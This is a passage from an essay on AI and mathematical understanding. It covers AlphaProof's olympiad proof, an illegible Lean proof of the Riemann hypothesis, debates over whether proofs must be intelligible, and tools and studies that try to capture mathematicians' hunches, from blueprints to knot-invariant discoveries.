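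People have also found strange axioms without computers. In 1952, Graham Higman and Bernhard Neumann found a single axiom for groups by using the operation x · y⁻¹. Venkatesh couldn't use the one-line definition in a course, although it is shorter than the usual one and has the same consequences.

### Two routes through an olympiad problem

Venkatesh's other example is a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad that AlphaProof solved. It asks for all positive whole numbers a and b for which the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a stops changing once n is large enough. The only solution is a = b = 1, which makes both expressions equal 2 for every n. If a = 1 and b = 2, the expressions are 3 and 2ⁿ + 1, and their greatest common divisor alternates between 3 and 1.

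Venkatesh began, as he usually does, with remainders on division by a prime p. He took logarithms in that arithmetic, and the algebra suggested that primes dividing ab + 1 would cause trouble. One way to fill in the details is to note that if p is an odd prime dividing ab + 1, then ab is congruent to −1 modulo p, so 1/a is congruent to −b. Modulo p, the powers of a and b repeat every p − 1 steps.

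- When n is one less than a multiple of p − 1, aⁿ is equivalent to 1/a, and so to −b. Therefore p divides aⁿ + b, and by the same argument it divides bⁿ + a. If the greatest common divisor eventually stops changing, p must divide both numbers for every large n.
- When n is a multiple of p − 1, aⁿ + b is equivalent to 1 + b, and bⁿ + a to 1 + a. So a and b are both equivalent to −1, and ab is equivalent to 1. But ab is also equivalent to −1, which is impossible when p is odd.

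Therefore no odd prime can divide ab + 1, so ab + 1 is a power of 2. Venkatesh ruled out every case except a = b = 1 by looking at remainders on division by 4.

AlphaProof used ab + 1 as the divisor, although it usually isn't prime. The same two steps then give a shorter proof, with a different repeat length for the powers. The first step shows that ab + 1 divides both numbers for every large n, and the second shows that it divides b + 1. That is possible only if a = 1, and by symmetry b = 1. This proof doesn't have to treat each prime separately or deal with powers of 2.

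Venkatesh doesn't know why AlphaProof chose ab + 1, and suggests that it may in effect have tried many divisors. He has good reasons for his own habit of choosing a prime. When the divisor is prime, we can divide and take logarithms much as we learned at school, so the method saves memory and works on many problems. With other divisors, division can fail. For example, 2 × 3 and 2 × 0 leave the same remainder on division by 6, but 3 and 0 do not. Venkatesh's first version of the argument contained this mistake of dividing where it wasn't valid. Arithmetic modulo a prime suits human minds, and he sees no particular reason why it should suit AlphaProof.

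The example also shows that people can recover the reason for a machine's choice. Choosing ab + 1 is useful because −b is equivalent to 1/a modulo ab + 1, and the whole proof depends on this. A number theorist can see it within minutes of reading the solution, but could not recover the reasons behind seventeen million lines of Lean as quickly.

*AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) looked for such differences on a larger scale by comparing AI and human proofs of propositions from Euclid's *Elements*. It reports that AI draws on earlier results in a distinctive way, and that its proofs are more likely to differ from human ones for propositions with more complex proofs.

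### A language that follows thought

These examples motivate Venkatesh's remark that a formal language that truly tracked mathematical thinking would be a model of part of the brain. He imagines a language in which we could measure how hard an argument is for people by counting the occurrences of the symbol Q. Existing formal languages have no such measure. A proof's length in lines is a poor guide, because a page of routine algebra may be easy to follow while one unexplained choice of Y is baffling. To design Venkatesh's language, we would have to know what people find hard, and he thinks that understanding the language would amount to understanding our own mental processes.

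This sets a much higher standard than faithfulness does. A faithful formalisation has to prove the right theorem, perhaps by the same steps, whereas Venkatesh's language would also have to reflect why those steps make sense to people. Mathematicians already try to do some of this through notation. Gauss chose ≡ for equal remainders because it resembles =, so that readers would carry over what they knew about equations. In 1904 Edward Huntington put circles around +, · and < in his axioms for Boolean algebra, partly as a reminder that these were undefined symbols, but the familiar signs inside still helped readers guess the useful interpretation.

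### The Riemann hypothesis without an explanation

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 made the dispute urgent. Experts accepted it within a day, but Alpöge released no paper to explain it. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

De Toffoli and Duede, who require proofs to be intelligible and shareable, add that a proof in the full sense should give people insight. They point out that for most of history, nobody could prove a new theorem without grasping the ideas that make it true. A proof also has a special status as evidence because it lets people believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it. Mathematicians routinely trust each other's results, but in principle each of them could check the proofs. On this account, the Lean file establishes that the Riemann hypothesis holds but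 doesn't serve the other purposes of a proof.

The dispute is partly about the word "proof". Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede can decline to call the Lean file a proof without doubting the theorem, just as people accepted the four-colour theorem while disliking its proof. Their stronger point is about checking for oneself. Reading the file at one line per second for eight hours a day would take more than a year and a half, and the reader would still have to understand what the tactics do. But a sceptic can also check the file by running it through several kernels, or through one they write themselves, which relies much less on other people's honesty than accepting a colleague's report does. This gives them independent reason to believe the theorem but doesn't help them understand it.

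Friedman calls belief in Lean's verdict an appeal to authority. In his essay for Proofs and Prompts, he treats Lean as a mechanised form of the scepticism that mathematicians practise on each other. To know a result, he has to study it until he has convinced himself. He takes an example from Bessis, the claim that a straight line meets a circle in at most two points. Anyone who tries to imagine a third point soon sees why there can't be one, and so comes to understand the claim by trying to refute it. Someone who leaves all the checking to a program misses this experience.

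Friedman is right about how doubting helps the doubter, but his standard for knowledge would exclude most of what mathematicians say they know. Thurston recalled learning as a graduate student that people freely cite theorems whose proofs they haven't read in full. Trust in Lean therefore adds to a long-standing division of labour, but for some theorems there may now be nobody who understands the proof.

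### The case for a proof that nobody follows

The opposing view starts from the fact that a theorem's truth doesn't depend on whether its readers understand it. Jaffe and Quinn, in their *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* (1994), accused Thurston of steering the discussion away from reliability. They regarded proof in the written record as the ultimate goal, and what Thurston called understanding as something a teacher might want to instil in students.

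Their reply quotes one of Thurston's examples, Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Thurston had written that experts quickly came to believe the proof because of its high-level ideas, long before anyone could check the details. The version Wiles announced in 1993 had a serious gap, which he and Richard Taylor repaired the following year. The experts had understood the ideas well and were still wrong about whether the proof was complete. Understanding does not replace checking, though it did help Wiles and Taylor make the repair.

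Avigad defends formal languages as useful models of informal mathematics. A model can omit details and still be useful, as when a physicist predicts a pendulum's swing while ignoring air resistance. A formal proof models the part of an argument that determines whether it is correct. Weatherall and Wolfson deny that this part explains why proofs are good, because a correct proof may establish something trivial or unconnected with the rest of mathematics. But this objection applies equally to dull informal proofs, and Lean users don't claim that every theorem the kernel accepts is worth having.

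### What Scholze learned

Formalisation might also produce understanding, and the Liquid Tensor Experiment is the best evidence that it can. Peter Scholze and Dustin Clausen wanted to make the methods of algebra work in analysis, the part of mathematics that deals with limits. For the real numbers, their approach depended on one theorem with an extremely intricate proof. In December 2020 Scholze described the theorem on Buzzard's blog and challenged people to formalise its proof. He had spent much of 2019 obsessed with the proof, and admitted that he still had "some small lingering doubts". He believed nobody else had dared to look at its details. Study groups around the world had worked through his lecture notes but stopped before reaching it.

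Johan Commelin led a group that took up the challenge in Lean. They finished the central technical result in May 2021 and the full theorem in July 2022. The proof was correct apart from minor imprecisions, and this settled Scholze's doubts.

Scholze wrote in June 2021 that he had also learned what makes the proof work. He had known that he needed to replace the real numbers with objects built from whole numbers, but not why this helped. The difficulty came from shapes that are not convex, where a straight line between two points of the shape can leave it. One such shape is the set of points (x, y) for which √|x| + √|y| is at most 1. It contains (1, 0) and (0, 1), but not the point (½, ½) halfway between them, since √½ + √½ is about 1.41.

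The team had to formalise a good deal of convex geometry to prove one of the standard lemmas that the argument needs. This made Scholze realise that the key step turns a non-convex problem about real numbers into a convex one about whole numbers. The team also found that a simpler, explicit construction could replace one of the proof's most advanced ingredients, which relies on deep results in topology.

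Scholze also credited Lean with more ordinary help. He had been unable to keep all the objects in the proof in his head at once. Lean always displays the current goal, so Commelin could formalise the central result while seeing only a step or two ahead. But this means that someone can formalise a proof without an overview of it. The new insight came to Scholze, who already knew the argument better than anyone and was watching people work out what it required. This is a single, favourable case, since both Scholze and the formalisers wanted to understand the proof. When an AI system formalises a proof unaided, people don't do the work through which Scholze learned.

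### Digesting what AI systems find

Mathematicians can also gain understanding by studying an AI-found result afterwards. McBurnett quotes Tao's 2026 lecture *Mathematics in the age of AI*, in which Tao argues that mathematicians should give less credit for being first to a proof and more for what he calls digestion, which includes explaining a result, checking it and finding "its right proof rather than its first proof".

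The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture shows that a short answer may still need explaining. We can check it by calculating that the map's Jacobian determinant is constant and that the map sends two different points to the same place. Neither calculation explains why anyone should have tried that map. Tao thought brute force could hardly have found it, and if he was right, there is probably some structure to explain. He published a post about it in July 2026, *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*.

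In an earlier case, people used what they learned. In 2023 Google DeepMind's system FunSearch looked for large cap sets, which are collections of strings of 0s, 1s and 2s that avoid a certain pattern among any three members. It searched by writing short programs that build these collections, and the researchers could read the programs. They noticed a symmetry in one of them, restricted the next search to collections with that symmetry, and obtained a better result.

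Such work doesn't always lead to insight into the mathematics. Venkatesh quotes the historian Stephanie Dick, who studied how mathematicians used AURA, a predecessor of OTTER. They had the program try cases and look for patterns, which they would once have done themselves on scratch paper, and the insights they gained were about how the program behaved.

Long proofs are much harder to digest. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) notes that, as far as anyone knows, nobody has read all 166 pages of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, though people presumably still could. It expects later proofs to be harder to read, because training mainly rewards proofs that the checker accepts, and nothing in the process favours a legible proof over an illegible one.

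The Riemann proof suggests that some of the illegibility is avoidable. In *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Landymore (2026) reports Alpöge's admission that a written version would take 60,000 pages, and that his original figure of more than 250,000 was a joke. Alpöge had decided that he couldn't produce anything readable, so he let the length grow, and he guessed that most of it was unnecessary. A developer could train a system to prefer shorter proofs, but OTTER's single axiom is very short and teaches a reader almost nothing. To reward legibility itself, the developer would need a measure of how hard people find an argument, which Venkatesh's imaginary symbol Q would provide. Without such a measure, they would have to ask readers, whose judgements are slow to collect and depend on what each reader already knows.

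## Tools that record a mathematician's hunches and sense of direction

Mathematicians leave most of their hunches and false starts out of a finished proof, so a reader usually has to guess why the author tried each step. Several groups have built tools to record these hunches and false starts. Here, a recorded hunch is usable if another person or a machine can act on it, and correctable if they can find out when it is wrong. A tool externalises a hunch if its record is both usable and correctable.

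"Try remainders on division by 3" passes this test. A stranger can apply it to any equation, and it proves that x² = 3y + 2 has no whole-number solutions. It produces no contradiction for x² = 7y + 3, but the stranger finds this out within a few lines. Remainders on division by 7 do give a contradiction there, because squares leave only 0, 1, 2 or 4. "This problem is really about symmetry" may be a deeper hunch, but a stranger could work on it for a month without knowing whether it had failed.

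### Blueprints

Blueprints, the plans behind large Lean projects, record a mathematician's sense of direction. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) includes a comparison of the mathematician to "a program manager who sets the architecture of the project", while people around the world fill in the gaps.

A blueprint can expose a bad plan. Suppose somebody tries to prove that √4 is not a fraction by copying the proof for √2. One entry in the blueprint is the lemma that if 4 divides a², then 4 divides a. The other is the theorem, which uses the lemma twice: if a² = 4b², then 4 divides a, so 4 also divides b, and a/b was not in lowest terms. The theorem follows from the lemma, but a volunteer who works on the lemma alone will soon try a = 2 and find that the lemma is false, because 4 divides 2² but not 2. The dependency diagram then shows which results depend on it.

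Mathematicians shared out work in this way before they had blueprints. When Gowers started the Polymath project, in which many people work on one problem online, Tao advised choosing problems that split into simpler ones that people could tackle in parallel, according to a profile of Tao in Quanta Magazine. In September 2025 an AI agent called Gauss formalised a strong form of the prime number theorem from a blueprint that people had written. When asked about human supervision in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025), Auguste Poiroux explained that the team refined the blueprint whenever the agent struggled. An agent's failure is less informative than a counterexample, because the lemma may be false, the step may be too large, or the agent may be too weak.

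Most blueprints also record a route that somebody has already found. The blueprint for the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture followed a finished proof, which Watkins (2025), in *Proof assistants (part 2)*, describes as a mostly self-contained paper of 33 pages. Such blueprints don't include abandoned routes. If every lemma in a blueprint is true but together they don't prove the theorem, checking the lemmas one at a time won't reveal the problem.

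Mathematicians' conversations preserve more of the search. Corneli, Martin and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the Way Mathematics Is Actually Done*, give the example of someone asking, "Can we do this for x + y? For e?" They built a prototype that stores such remarks, and the relations between them, as a network that a program can search. They modelled only the reasoning that people communicate, because they thought the underlying intuitions would be hard to model. The prototype can therefore record that someone suspected an analogy, but it doesn't determine whether it holds.

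### A program that works like a student

Another approach is to write down the habits mathematicians use to choose the next step. The oldest such program, Newell and Simon's Logic Theory Machine of 1956, used rules its designers drew from watching themselves prove theorems. Most researchers lost interest in this approach after Robinson's 1965 method turned out to be far more effective, although people often couldn't follow its proofs. Ganesalingam and Gowers returned to it in *A fully automatic problem solver with human-style output* (2013). They argued that people somehow avoid the explosion of possibilities that defeats large searches, and that a program might need to copy how people do it.

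One of their examples concerns open sets. A set in the plane is open if each of its points has some room around it: for every point x in the set, there is a distance δ such that everything closer to x than δ is also in the set. The program proves that the overlap of two open sets, A and B, is open as follows:

1. It expands the definition of its goal. Given a point x in the overlap, it needs a suitable δ.
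2. It splits the information about x into "x is in A" and "x is in B".
3. Because A is open, there is a distance η within which every point is in A. Similarly, there is a distance θ for B.
4. It can deduce nothing more that helps, so it leaves δ blank and carries on as if it had chosen a value.
5. Working backwards from the goal, it finds that δ must be at most η and at most θ.
6. Its library contains a standard solution to this problem, which is to take the smaller of the two.

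When several moves are possible, the program follows a fixed order of priority, which Ganesalingam and Gowers based on how safe each move is. Splitting a statement into its parts loses nothing, so the program does it immediately. Expanding a definition has low priority because it can rule out a shorter argument that uses the concept as a whole. Leaving a blank comes last because people treat it as a last resort.

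This ordering is a small, explicit sense of direction, but it can go wrong. When asked to prove that the overlap of two subgroups H and K is a subgroup, the program takes two elements x and y of the overlap and has to show that their product lies in both subgroups. It can first deduce that the inverse of x is in H, which is true but useless here. Ganesalingam and Gowers traced this to the rule that puts drawing consequences ahead of working back from the goal, and suggested ways to change it.

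They also tested whether the program's proofs could pass for human ones. For each of five problems, they posted three proofs on Gowers's blog, by the program, an undergraduate and a PhD student, without saying that a computer had written any of them. Readers criticised the program's proofs and usually preferred the human ones, but nobody suspected a computer. When a later post revealed that the program had written one proof in each set, roughly half the voters identified it. The test shows that the program's text was plausible, but not that the program thinks as people do. The problems were also easy, and the program couldn't attempt proofs by contradiction because its designers didn't yet understand what prompts people to try one.

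### Proofs without rabbits

Harder proofs often contain a step that seems to come from nowhere, which Gowers calls a rabbit out of a hat. He calls a proof motivated if people would judge it free of such steps. In *What library reasoning is acceptable in a motivated proof?* (2022), he aimed for a finite set of types of move that could generate every motivated proof. In *Creating a database of motivated proofs* (September 2025), he announced a public collection of such proofs.

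The choice of ab + 1 in the olympiad problem that AlphaProof solved is a good example of a rabbit. One of Gowers's moves, the metavariable, shows how one could find it. A metavariable is a more flexible version of the blank in the program's proof about open sets. We want a number m that divides both aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a for infinitely many n, so we write m without choosing its value and work out what conditions it must satisfy. As in AlphaProof's argument, if m has no factor in common with a or b, then aⁿ and bⁿ are equivalent to 1/a and 1/b modulo m for suitable n. So m must divide 1/a + b and 1/b + a, working modulo m. Multiplying the first by a and the second by b gives the same condition, that m divides ab + 1. The obvious choice for m is ab + 1.

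Gowers's group is building an interface to enforce such reasoning. Users can't type, but they can select expressions already on the screen, click buttons, choose from short menus, and accept or reject suggestions. To use an expression such as ab + 1, they have to generate it. They may bring in a known theorem only if it is obvious in the context. Gowers's rule of thumb is that a result is obvious if it is among the first that ChatGPT suggests in reply to a fair prompt. When he told ChatGPT that he had a function f and wanted to find a z with f(z) = 1, its second suggestion was the intermediate value theorem, which says that a continuous function takes every value between any two of its values.

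This rule is easy to apply, but what counts as obvious depends on the model. A result that only an expert would have thought of in 2025 may count as obvious under a stronger model in 2027. Gowers recognises that a model might also make a highly unobvious suggestion that happens to work, and he plans to have human moderators check the entries.

If users can't reproduce a proof with the permitted moves, either the proof contains an idea that nobody has explained or the list of moves is too short. Such failures make it possible to correct the account of a mathematician's sense of direction, though people have to decide which explanation applies. The project aims to collect about 1,000 proofs in two years. In March 2026, *Towards a database of motivated proofs* (Gowers, 2026) described the working prototype as very preliminary.

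### A nose for direction

Gowers wants the database partly for training AI systems, because published proofs don't show the thinking behind them. Gowers (2026) wrote *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* in August, a few days after OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems. He suspected that language models succeed largely by knowing a great deal and trying many ideas quickly, whereas people have to abandon unpromising ideas early. He called the ability to do this a "nose" for progress.

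His evidence was mostly his own conversations with ChatGPT. ChatGPT would report that it had reduced a problem to a narrower one, which sounded promising until it had happened five times with no obvious progress. He also noted that when experts looked closely at a solution, they often found that its ideas weren't very new. He admitted that such evidence is hard to interpret, since nobody can be sure whether a model came up with a deep idea or found it in the literature. He expected models to develop a nose for promising directions soon, perhaps within a year or two.

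He also said that a sign they had would be a proof as surprising as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem, using a method that seems natural in hindsight. The Riemann proof of November 2026 may meet this standard, but mathematicians can't judge its method until someone makes it readable.

Some researchers are trying to formalise how mathematicians choose questions. *On the mechanical creation of mathematical concepts* (2025) proposes that a mathematician generates auxiliary questions whose answers would shift their belief in the main conjecture. We can measure the shift with relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. A calculation that moves confidence from 50% to 95% yields about 0.71 bits, while one that moves it from 50% to 55% yields about 0.007 bits. If both take a day, the mathematician should do the one expected to have the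 larger effect. This rule is usable only if someone can estimate the shift before doing the work. It also takes the conjecture as given, so it doesn't explain why anyone should care about the conjecture. The paper also says that a mathematician's vocabulary determines which calculations are available, so a new concept can let them ask informative questions that nobody could ask before.

A team at UCLA that includes Tao has a grant for a system with a wider aim. In UCLA Samueli's *UCLA Computer Scientists, Mathematician Terence Tao Awarded Laude Moonshots Grant*, the computer scientist Amit Sahai describes it as one that also "asks what might be true". So far this is a goal. A program can check an answer, but it's harder to check whether a question was interesting, because mathematicians may take years to find out what it leads to.

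### A network that noticed something about knots

A neural network can also help people notice a pattern they didn't suspect. *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (Davies, Veličković and colleagues, 2021) applied this idea to knots, which are closed loops in space. Most of the basic types of knot are hyperbolic, which means the space around them has a natural geometry in which we can measure lengths and volumes. Topologists also calculate a whole number called the signature, which carries information about surfaces in four dimensions. Nobody had known of a connection between the signature and this geometry.

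Davies and colleagues trained a network to predict a knot's signature from a list of geometric measurements. It did much better than chance, which suggested that the signature and the measurements were related. They then calculated how sensitive its predictions were to small changes in each measurement. Three had the most effect, and a second network that used only those three was almost as accurate.

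All three describe a tube around the knot. If we cut the surface of the tube open and lay it flat, we get a parallelogram. One side, the longitude, runs along the knot and has length λ. The other, the meridian, runs around the tube, and we can describe it as going p across and q up. The mathematicians combined these numbers into a new quantity, the natural slope:

slope = λp / (p² + q²)

The slope measures how far the parallelogram is from being a rectangle, for which p and the slope are both 0. Davies, Juhász and colleagues (2021) found in *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* that the slope is usually close to twice the signature. For the knot called 12a52, λ is 27.72, p is −1.28 and q is 0.51, so the slope is −18.6, and twice the signature is −16. For the stevedore knot, the slope is 1.8 and the signature is 0.

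Their first conjecture was that the gap between the slope and twice the signature is at most a constant times the knot's volume, plus another constant. Several large collections of knots supported it, but it was false. Counterexamples come from taking a suitable knot and adding full twists to three neighbouring strands that run in the same direction. Each twist lowers the slope by about 9 but twice the signature by only about 8, so the gap grows by about 1 per twist. The volume stays below a fixed limit, so with enough twists the gap exceeds any bound of the conjectured kind.

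The space around such heavily twisted knots contains very short loops. Davies and colleagues corrected the conjecture by including the injectivity radius, which measures how much room there is around each point before the space closes up on itself. Short loops make this radius small. They proved that the gap is at most a constant times the volume divided by the cube of the radius. In their data the constant has to be at least 0.234, and they suggest that 0.3 may be enough. They also proved a version without the radius that corrects the slope separately for certain short loops.

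The conjecture passed the test for externalisation because people could use it and then refute it. The mistake had not shown up in the large collections of knots, but the mathematicians found it by deliberately constructing knots. They could do this because they had an explicit formula and could work out how twisting changes it.

Davies and colleagues also studied Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials, which describe certain symmetries. A 40-year-old conjecture states that one can calculate each polynomial from an associated diagram of points and arrows without its labels. A neural network predicted the polynomials well, and by analysing which arrows it relied on, the mathematicians found a way to split the diagrams and a formula for the polynomial based on the split. They conjectured that the formula works for every such split and checked about three million cases. If true, this would settle the old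 conjecture for these symmetries.

In *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition*, Davis (2021) argued that people had exaggerated the importance of this work. In his view, conventional statistics would probably have been enough for the knot result. He thought the network played a larger part in the other result, but that its role was not very different from what experimental mathematicians had done for decades. He also thought it misleading to say the network guides intuition, since it mainly rules out many possible conjectures and identifies a few worth studying.

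His description seems accurate. Choosing which of many measurements to think about is part of a sense of direction, even if a simpler statistical method could have made that choice. *Is deep learning a useful tool for the pure mathematician?* (2023) similarly claims that deep learning helps most with the intuitive parts of the work, such as spotting patterns, guessing where counterexamples might be and choosing what to calculate next. The method needs many examples that a computer can generate, and patterns that show up in examples small enough to calculate.

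### A different formalism for each context

The natural slope is one formula for all hyperbolic knots. Supporters of "live theory", an approach developed in the AI safety community by a researcher known as Sahil, think some insights have no single formula. Groundless, the group that promotes it, compares an ordinary theory to a mass email that begins "Dear {FirstName}". The template reaches everyone but includes nothing specific to each reader except a name. An AI model could instead write each person a different email from a prompt describing what the sender wants to say. Similarly, the group proposes that researchers share informal "theory-prompts", from which AI would generate a formalism for each situation.

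Live Conversational Threads is a prototype of this idea. According to its developer, Aditya Adiga, it picks out the threads of a research conversation, shows how they are related, and lets users mark possible insights, which AI then turns into formalisms for different contexts. For example, a researcher who studies the inner workings of AI systems might discuss deception by those systems with one who designs tests of their behaviour. Adiga doubts that a single definition of deception could serve both, so each would get their own. He cites Tao's post-rigorous stage, and wants people who have reached it to be able to exchange hunches directly, without waiting for a finished theory.

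In Erdős problem 741, "density" could reasonably be translated in several ways, and the answer depended on which one people chose. A tool that produced all of these translations from one conversation would have been useful. But mathematicians could compare them because each was exact, and they could argue about which one Erdős had meant.

Correction is harder in live theory. If a formalism fails in one context, the insight may be wrong or the AI may have translated it badly, and someone can always try another translation. An insight that can survive every failure this way can't be corrected. The developers could reduce the problem by recording every formalism made from an insight and how it worked in use, so that people would stop relying on an insight whose translations kept failing.

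One sympathetic reader asked what exactly the group means by "sensitivity", a central term in its writing, and another asked for clearer core arguments. A supporter replied with a list of short claims, such as that cheap, fast AI will be able to create structure on demand from informal prompts. These claims explain the idea but don't test it. The evidence so far is an early public version and feedback from people who tried the prototype at retreats. Adiga expects the mathematical quality of its output to improve, but he describes no trial in which someone relied on a generated formalism and learned whether it was right. The prototype records hunches, but nobody has yet shown that other people can use or correct them.

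### Watching mathematicians at blackboards

All these tools depend on people knowing what their hunches are and being willing to state them. Researchers can also observe mathematicians while they work. Computational Complexity's *Learning the Mathematical Process* (2025) suggests an exhibit of mathematicians at work, like the museum exhibits where visitors watch scientists prepare fossils. For *An information-theoretic foreshadowing of mathematicians' sudden insights* (2025), Tabatabaeian, O'bi and colleagues filmed mathematicians at work.

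Researchers filmed mathematicians working alone at blackboards on problems from the Putnam competition, a contest for undergraduates so hard that the median score is usually 0 or 1 out of 120. Across 14 sessions, they recorded 4,653 shifts in the mathematicians' attention from one piece of writing to another, and 27 moments when someone expressed a sudden insight aloud, with words such as "Oh I see!"

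They then measured how surprising each shift of attention was, given the person's recent behaviour. The surprisal of a shift with probability P is −log₂ P, so a shift with probability 1 scores 0, one with probability 1/2 scores 1, and one with probability 1/16 scores 4. Surprisal rose in the period before insights. Scientific American's *Scientists See ‘Eureka’ Moments in Mathematicians’ Chalkboard Writings* reports that this period lasted about two minutes and that the study included six mathematicians.

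Tabatabaeian and colleagues compare this to systems that become unstable before they change suddenly, such as an ecosystem about to collapse. On this account, a mathematician's old understanding becomes less stable before a new one replaces it. The data also fit another explanation, that frustrated people look around the board more and sometimes find a connection that way. Six people are too few to show how general the pattern is.

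Tabatabaeian imagines software that would use the measurement to avoid interrupting someone who is about to have an idea. But the measurement indicates only when an insight may be coming, not what it is, so it doesn't record the hunch itself. People can also call out "I see!" when they are mistaken, and the only way to tell whether they were right is to check the mathematics on the board.

### Formalised or only copied?

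Suppose a network predicts signatures well but nobody has found the natural slope. The network is a long list of numbers, called weights, and a procedure for combining them with a knot's measurements. Turing's person with squared paper could carry out the procedure by hand, given enough time, so the network is as mechanical as any formal system, and anyone with a copy can use it.

We can also correct the network's predictions one at a time by calculating each knot's signature. But the network doesn't give us a general claim to prove or refute, and we can't tell from its weights which knots it will get wrong. The slope and the first conjecture about it fit on one line, so the mathematicians could predict that twisting would break the conjecture. When a hunch exists only in a network's weights, a machine can run it as a procedure, but nobody has yet stated it.

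*AI has its own style in mathematical proving* found that when AI systems proved propositions from Euclid, the earlier results they cited overlapped nearly twice as much between AI runs as between AI and human proofs. The pattern held across different models. This shows that the systems haven't just reproduced Euclid's sense of which earlier result to use. If they had simply absorbed people's habits, their proofs should resemble human proofs about as closely as they resemble each other. The difference may come from shared training methods, and it doesn't show that the AI choices are better.

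In the knot example, the mathematicians did the formalising after they had used the network, when they asked which measurements mattered and wrote a formula combining them.
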